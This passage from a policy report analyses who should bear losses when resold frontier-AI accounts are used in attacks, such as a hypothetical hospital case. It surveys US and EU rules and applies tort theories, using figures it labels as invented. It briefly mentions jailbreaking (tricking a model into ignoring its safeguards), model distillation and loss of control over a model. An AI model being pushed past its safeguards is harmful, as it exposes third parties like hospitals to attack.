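Data centres that were already serving these companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Otherwise the usual export penalties apply. Companies can comment until January 19, so the threshold could still change. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. The firm also regards the bureau's position on the legality of earlier rentals as contestable, and the 2009 opinion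 gives operators a good argument against it.

The bureau also intends to pressure governments. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new licence requirements. A similar threat over AI accounts might persuade Indonesia to pursue the merchants who recruit villagers, but carrying it out would also hurt Indonesian exporters who had nothing to do with the trade in accounts.

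### Bills and warnings

The FRONTIER Act, which members of the US House of Representatives introduced on July 23, 2026, is still pending. Whitford (2026), in *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption*, reports that it would require transparency and outside audits from developers of the most advanced models, and let the Commerce Department suspend a model in an emergency. Developers would have 72 hours to report incidents such as the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model. Reselling an account is not among the incidents they would have to report. The bill would also override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, including much of what California and New York require.

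The Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order only after finding in writing that there was an imminent catastrophic risk, again meaning at least 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage. The order would initially last 45 days, and the developer would get a prompt hearing at which the government had to prove its case. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day. This would be much closer to the fair statutory process Anthropic called for when it received the Fable 5 directive. The Secretary could also restrict a model instead of suspending it, perhaps by limiting it to verified users. The provider would then depend on those users not selling their access.

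The bill would create a public register of large AI developers and require them to disclose their ultimate owners, but it would not require them to know who uses their models.

A House proposal on model extraction comes closer to covering the proxy trade. Under a draft by Representative Bill Huizenga, the government would identify entities in China and Russia that improperly query American models to copy them, according to Bloomberg's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026). It would then consider putting them on the Commerce Department's trade blacklist or using the president's emergency economic powers against them. The main targets would be companies like those Anthropic accused of distillation. A proxy operator in China might be covered if it knowingly helped them, but one in Indonesia apparently would not.

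Sanctions under those emergency powers would also affect payment companies, because American banks and card networks generally can't deal with an entity whose assets the government has blocked. But they would have to recognise the entity, and a sanctioned proxy could ask buyers to pay a company with a different name.

The most direct American proposal on checking users is about children. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would require chatbot companies to verify each account holder's age and repeat the check periodically. Repeat checks would make it harder for a teenager to keep using an account that someone else had verified, though that person could pass the check again on the teenager's behalf.

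Official advice on proxy accounts has mostly been warnings, such as the White House's in April 2026. A warning imposes no duty, but it can matter in court, as it did for the pharmacy in *Direct Sales*.

### Where no duty exists

The table sets these rules against the four parties. It covers duties that concern users, resale or misuse.

| Rule and status in December 2026 | Account holder | Reseller | Provider or data-centre operator | Payment intermediary |
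|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code: in force | None | None for ordinary AI accounts | Reduce serious risks and report incidents; vetting users is optional | None |
| California SB 53: in force | None | None | Follow its own published framework; report the gravest incidents | None |
| New York RAISE Act: starts January 1, 2027 | None | None | Similar to California, with a shorter deadline | None |
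| China's synthetic-media rules: in force | Pass an identity check before publishing | None on resale | Check users' identity | None |
| US cloud proposal of 2024: apparently never finalised | None | Identify customers, if authorised and foreign | Identify foreign customers and police foreign resellers | None |
| Fable 5 directive: lifted June 30, 2026 | Possibly, to keep foreign nationals out | Possibly the same | Block all foreign nationals | None |
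| US remote-access rule: in force | None | A licence in some cases | Know who owns customers; get a licence above the threshold | None |
| FRONTIER Act: pending | None | None | Audits, incident reports and emergency orders | None |
| House draft on model extraction: draft in April 2026 | None | Possible sanctions in China or Russia | None | Refuse business from anyone under blocking sanctions |

The rules in the table leave gaps for both the holder and the payment intermediary. None forbids an ordinary holder from selling a verified account, and only export controls might have made her responsible for who used it. Contract and criminal law already cover part of the holder's gap. The only rules in the table that apply to the payment intermediary are sanctions, and a bank can comply with those by checking names against a list, without knowing that AI access was for sale.

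The third gap, in the reseller's column, is that an unauthorised proxy operator selling Claude by the token has almost no duties under any of these rules, even though it can read every request its customers send. Authorised resellers, by contrast, can lose their agreements, and Chinese companies that rent enough chips now need a licensed data centre.

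## Ways to divide responsibility, applied to one case

Frontier AI rules place almost no duties on the tester or the reseller in the hospital case, so a court or legislature would have to decide who should bear the $2 million loss. Lawyers and economists have developed several tests for dividing accident losses, which give different answers here. Nobody knows how often people resell accounts or how often buyers attack anyone, so the figures below for resale, attacks, precautions and blame are invented.

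### Fault and the Hand formula

American accident law ordinarily makes someone who causes harm pay for it only if they were careless, a rule known as fault. Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known definition of carelessness in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). Two men from a tug in New York harbour had adjusted the lines holding a row of barges, and six barges drifted away. One of them, the *Anna C*, hit a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody noticed the leak because the man in charge of the barge had been ashore for 21 hours. It sank with its cargo of flour.

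Hand reasoned that the barge owner's duty depended on how likely the barge was to break loose, how much harm would follow, and how great a burden it would be to prevent. In algebraic terms, a person is careless if they skip a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the loss, L. The court held that someone should have been aboard during working hours, and made the owner bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

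Suppose a resold AI account has a 0.5% chance each year of leading to an attack that costs a hospital $2 million. The expected loss is $10,000 a year per resold account. Suppose also that the provider can prevent 80% of that loss by giving each account holder a hardware key and occasionally checking that they still have it, at a cost of $40 per account. This would save $8,000 a year per resold account, but the provider doesn't know which accounts are resold, so it has to pay $40 for every account.

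| | Ordinary accounts | Trusted-access accounts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share resold | 0.1% | 2% |
| Expected loss per account | $10 | $200 |
| Saving from the key check | $8 | $160 |
| Cost of the key check | $40 | $40 |
| Careless to skip it? | No | Yes |

The check costs $40 per account and is assumed to prevent $8,000 of loss per resold account, so it breaks even when holders resell 0.5% of accounts. The $8,000 is 80% of the loss, which is generous because a willing seller can send the buyer a spare key or log in for them. If the check prevented only 20%, the break-even share would rise to 2%, and the check would only just be worth doing for trusted accounts.

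The formula is harsh on victims of attacks made through ordinary accounts. Suppose a provider has a million such accounts, holders resell 1,000 of them, and the buyers attack five hospitals a year. Under the formula, the provider wasn't careless to skip the key check, so the hospitals bear the whole $10 million. Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi (2016) call this the residual loss, the loss that remains when everyone has taken proper care. The victim bears it under fault rules, and the injurer under strict liability. Their paper, *Sharing Residual Liability*, argues that splitting it between the two sometimes works better than either rule, and cites research showing that this needn't make people less careful, because the loss is split only when both have taken proper care.

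*Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* makes a related argument for treating outsiders differently. It would keep the Hand formula for people who deal with each other voluntarily, such as the tester and the provider. When a third party is harmed, as the hospital was, it would divide the loss according to how much of it each party's activity caused.

Courts may not follow the formula. Wright, in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"*, points out that judges seldom mention it and that it almost never explains their decisions. Hand himself mentioned it in only eleven opinions. Wright thinks judges instead consider the parties' rights and their relationships with each other. Such a judge might not be persuaded by a provider's proof that a million security keys would have cost more than the harm to the five crippled hospitals.

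### Who could prevent the harm most cheaply?

Guido Calabresi took a different approach in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), which Coleman, in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, considers the most important book on tort theory in fifty years. Calabresi would put the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider". His way of finding this party is to suppose that the loss has fallen on someone at random, and ask whom that person would find it most worthwhile to pay to prevent such losses.

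In the hospital case that seems to be the tester. She could have avoided an expected loss of $10,000 by turning down $300. The provider has to spend $2,000 checking 50 trusted accounts to find one that was resold, and this saves only $8,000.

However, Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972), in *Hacia un test para determinar la responsabilidad objetiva*, a Spanish translation of their *Yale Law Journal* article, describe a version of the test that favours making the provider pay. A court looks for the party best able to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the result. The tester can't tell whether her buyer is the one in 200 who will attack somebody. The provider has records of thousands of accounts and can try a precaution on some of them before applying it to all.

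The court also wouldn't have to decide whether a $40 check was worthwhile. A provider that had to pay for the attacks would have its own reason to work that out. It might find something cheaper for ordinary accounts, such as a limit on use, that a judge wouldn't have thought of.

Calabresi and Hirschoff accept that the party best placed to do the calculation isn't always best placed to act on it. Here the provider is better placed to do the calculation, but the tester could act on it more easily because she only had to say no. The reseller might have been well placed to do both, since he dealt with the buyer and could have asked questions, but nobody can find him.

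### Defendants with nothing to lose

Making the tester bear the loss works only if she has assets to lose. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that liability deters people only up to the value of what they own. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability the same as one that creates $30,000.

Suppose the tester has $3,000. Even if the hospital were certain to trace the attack to her and win its lawsuit, the expected cost of selling the login would be 0.5% of $3,000, or $15, and she gets $300 for it. If she cared only about the average outcome, she would need to own more than $60,000 before the threat of a lawsuit outweighed the $300. Raising her liability from $2 million to $20 million would make no difference.

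The reseller's position is different from the tester's, although economists have often treated the two as the same. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish the judgment-proof injurer, who can't pay, from the "disappearing defendant", whom nobody can catch. Better records might help the hospital find the reseller, but they wouldn't increase what the tester can pay.

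Shavell considers several remedies, and most of them fit the tester badly. The law could require her to buy insurance. With the invented numbers, a fair premium for a trusted account would be $200 a year. But insurance encourages care only if the insurer can observe it and adjust the price, and an insurer can't see her hand over a login. She might therefore be less careful with insurance than with her own $3,000 at stake.

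The law could instead limit trusted access to people with at least $2 million in assets. That would exclude nearly every independent tester, including those who could easily pay $200 a year for the risk they create. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that both kinds of requirement can wrongly keep people with few assets out of an activity. Another remedy in the 1986 article is to extend liability to a richer party who can control the injurer's conduct, which in this case would be the provider.

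### Two ways to split a judgment

If a court finds several parties at fault, who pays also depends on how it divides the judgment. Under proportionate liability, each defendant pays only for its own share of the fault. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole amount from any one of them. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rich defendant who is 1% at fault and a poor one who is 98% at fault. Under joint and several liability, the rich defendant can end up paying almost everything.

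Suppose a jury decides that the buyer was 60% to blame for the hospital attack, the reseller 15%, the tester 15% and the provider 10%. The buyer and the reseller have vanished, and the tester has $3,000. The card company isn't in the table because a jury would probably find that it wasn't careless.

| Rule | Tester pays | Provider pays | Hospital bears |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fault; the provider took proper care | $3,000 | $0 | $1,997,000 |
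| Fault; careless provider; proportionate liability | $3,000 | $200,000 | $1,797,000 |
| Fault; careless provider; joint and several liability | $3,000 | $1,997,000 | $0 |
| Strict liability for the provider | $3,000 | $1,997,000 | $0 |

With joint and several liability, the provider could demand $1,797,000 back from the others, but it would have nobody to collect from.

Many American states use rules in between. Some apply joint and several liability only to a defendant who is mostly to blame, so a provider with 10% of the fault would owe only $200,000. Others divide an uncollectible share among the remaining parties, sometimes including a careless victim. Suppose the jury shifted 10% of the blame from the buyer to the hospital for leaving its systems unpatched. The hospital and the provider would split what the tester couldn't pay, and each would bear $998,500, including their own shares.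 Under joint and several liability, the hospital would lose only its own 10%, or $200,000.

Juries may also blame the AI model, which can't be a defendant. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to divide the fault for hypothetical accidents involving AI as jurors would. About 36% blamed the AI system in at least one case. The researchers then told them that it couldn't legally be at fault. In 73% of the judgments that had blamed the AI, participants moved some of that blame to the victim or the person using the AI, instead of moving it all to the company that deployed it. The figure was 27% after allowing for people who had increased everyone else's share proportionally. Under proportionate liability, every 10 percentage points of blame that moved from the provider to the missing buyer would cost the hospital $200,000.

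Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. The experiment found little evidence that jurors would invent a small amount of fault to make a rich company pay. Only 10 of 258 judgments crossed a legal threshold after participants learned about it, compared with 3 of 131 in the control group. But the cases involved fictional companies, and real jurors will know that OpenAI is rich. The proposal covers only unintentional acts, so it would have to be broader to help a hospital whose attacker meant to do harm.

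### Four schemes on the same facts

A legislature could choose among four broad schemes. The table shows what the hospital would recover under each, depending on whether the provider made the $40 key check. In the last column, the provider made the check, but the tester got around it by logging in for the buyer.

| Scheme | Provider skipped the check | Provider made the check |
|---|---:|---:|
| The account holder pays | $3,000 | $3,000 |
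| The provider pays, careful or not | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| An ordered list of payers | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Set duties with a safe harbour | $2,000,000 | $3,000 |

The last row assumes that a provider that breaks a set duty is jointly and severally liable.

### Making the account holder pay

The case for charging the account holder is that only the tester knew both that she had passed the check and that somebody else was using the account. Arbel and colleagues would apply a similar principle to AI agents. Under their proposal, agents would act through a new kind of corporation with identifiable human owners, who could be responsible for harm they could reasonably have averted. A law for account holders with the same limit would cover the tester but not someone whose password had been stolen.

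The person on file often understood the arrangement least. A villager who took $10 for a selfie could lose everything she owns to a hospital she has never heard of, while the merchant who recruited her keeps his profit.

A legislature could reduce this problem by punishing the knowing sale of an account and exempting holders who had no reason to understand what they were selling. The penalty could also be much smaller than $2 million, because it would apply to every sale the authorities discovered, not only to the one in 200 that led to an attack. The tester could afford a $1,000 fine, and it would outweigh her $300 if she had more than a 30% chance of being caught.

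This might deter professionals with trusted accounts, though the evidence from money mules that punishing account holders reduces crime is weak. It would do less to stop recruiters, who could look for people the law excuses. The hospital would still recover only $3,000.

### Making the provider pay

The published proposal closest to provider-centred liability is much narrower than this scheme, which would cover every resold account. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) refers to its author's earlier argument that AI developers should face strict, limited and exclusive liability for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents. A $2 million loss at one hospital would probably be too small to qualify.

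Under a broad version, the hospital gets its money without proving that anyone was careless. The provider has a reason to install the keys on trusted accounts, since each key costs $40 and saves $160. It can spread the remaining cost among its members.

A provider could object that the tester's sale caused the harm, not the provider's own conduct. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers a similar defence for a developer whose user has "jailbroken" a model (tricked it into ignoring its safeguards), and accepts that defence only when the method was sophisticated. The tester's method, posting a spare key to a stranger, hardly counts as sophisticated.

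The objection about exclusion is harder to answer. Suppose a provider earns $60 a year from an ordinary account, and people in a particular country resell 2% of their accounts. The provider can expect to pay $200 an account for attacks, or $80 if it pays for the key check and the attacks that still get through. Either way it would lose less by leaving the country, which would shut out 49 honest customers for every seller. Emigrants and people in poor countries, where merchants can recruit sellers cheaply, would be most at risk of being shut out.

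A legislature could keep the provider in that country by capping its liability at $500,000 an attack. Its expected liability would fall to $50 an account, leaving a small profit. But the hospital would lose up to $1.5 million, and the key check would save the provider only $40, the same as it costs. With any lower cap, the provider would save money by skipping a precaution that prevents $160 of harm. A cap therefore weakens the provider's financial incentive to take precautions, just as the tester's poverty weakens hers.

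Limiting strict liability to trusted-access accounts is a better answer, because the provider chose to loosen the safeguards on those accounts. Ordinary customers in poor countries would keep their access. Providers might still favor large companies over independent researchers, because large companies' indemnities are worth more.

Full compensation could also make hospitals less careful. The law could refuse to compensate careless victims, but Calabresi and Hirschoff explain that injurers may then take too little care. If the injurer could prevent a $100 accident for $5 and the victim could prevent it for $50, the injurer may do nothing, expecting the victim either to prevent it or to go uncompensated. Calabresi and Hirschoff would refuse compensation only when the victim could have prevented the accident more cheaply than the injurer.

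### An ordered list of payers

In *Carroll Towing*, the tug's owner had a legal right to limit what it paid. The Second Circuit made the company that had chartered the tug pay what the owner's limited fund couldn't cover, and held a railroad "secondarily liable" after that. A legislature could rank the parties to an AI resale in the same way, with the buyer paying first, then the reseller, the holder and the provider. Each would pay what the ones before it couldn't, whether or not it had been careless. This is harsher than Singapore's scheme for phishing losses, in which a company pays only if it broke a listed duty.

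The ranking would matter most if one of the parties ranked ahead of the provider had money. If an established company had sold the login without asking the buyer's name, it would pay before the provider did. Providers would therefore have a reason to deal only with solvent or insured resellers, and to keep records long enough to identify them.

In the hospital case, the parties who would have to pay before the provider have $3,000 between them. A provider could fairly say that this is strict liability with a long delay, because the hospital would have to chase a buyer and a reseller nobody can find before it got paid. The delay is easy to remove if the provider pays the hospital at once and then tries to recover the money from the others, much as British banks repay scam victims first and settle between themselves afterwards.

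That speeds up payment but leaves the provider with almost the whole bill, so it has the same reason to avoid risky customers as under strict liability.

### Set duties with a safe harbour

Set duties are the most predictable of the four approaches. *Acting with AI* (2026) warns that, without a workable way to divide fault, either victims go uncompensated or developers face such uncertain liability that they may innovate less or move to another jurisdiction. A fixed list of precautions would remove much of that uncertainty.

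A legislature can also use the Hand formula to choose what goes on the list. With the numbers above, the list should require the key check for trusted accounts but not for ordinary ones. A provider that followed the list could accept customers from a risky country without worrying that one of them might cost it $2 million.

The safe harbour in *Operational Agency* (2026) is much narrower. It would protect developers only from harm that a reasonable developer could not have predicted and that no flaw in the safety design made possible. Resale is predictable, so a provider probably couldn't rely on this safe harbour in the hospital case.

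The hospital still can't collect from a provider that followed the list, which is the main drawback of any safe harbour. If 200 of 10,000 trusted accounts are resold, we'd expect about one attack a year without the key check and about one every five years with it.

A fund could pay the victim of that remaining attack. Shavell notes that some American states have funds for people injured by drivers who can't pay, and that car insurers contribute to New Jersey's. An AI fund would need $400,000 a year to cover the attacks that got past the key check, which means a levy of $40 on each trusted account. The check and the levy together would cost $80 an account, less than the $200 expected loss without either.

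A legislature could then combine three parts:

- set duties for providers, with a safe harbour for those that comply
- a fund, paid for by a flat levy on trusted accounts, that covers victims when the listed precautions fail
- a modest fine for holders who knowingly sell access.

This report's combination of these parts is based on the invented numbers and doesn't appear in any published proposal described here. Its main advantage is that every member pays the same levy, so a provider saves nothing by turning away an applicant from a poor country. The fine is small enough for the tester to pay and doesn't apply to a villager who was deceived.

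Like any list of set precautions, this one would need updating. If sellers learned to get around the check and it prevented only 20% of the loss, the levy would have to rise to $160 an account, bringing the total to $200, the same as with no check. Everyone would at least see the levy rising. The fund would also have to establish that an attack came through a resold account, which may be impossible if the provider has deleted its logs.

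Ordinary accounts would need a different levy. At the invented 0.5% risk, it would be $10 per account each year, which is a lot for someone on a free plan. But most people who buy resold ordinary accounts seem to want cheap access rather than help with an attack. If only one resold account in 10,000 led to an attack like the one on the hospital, the levy would be 20 cents a year.
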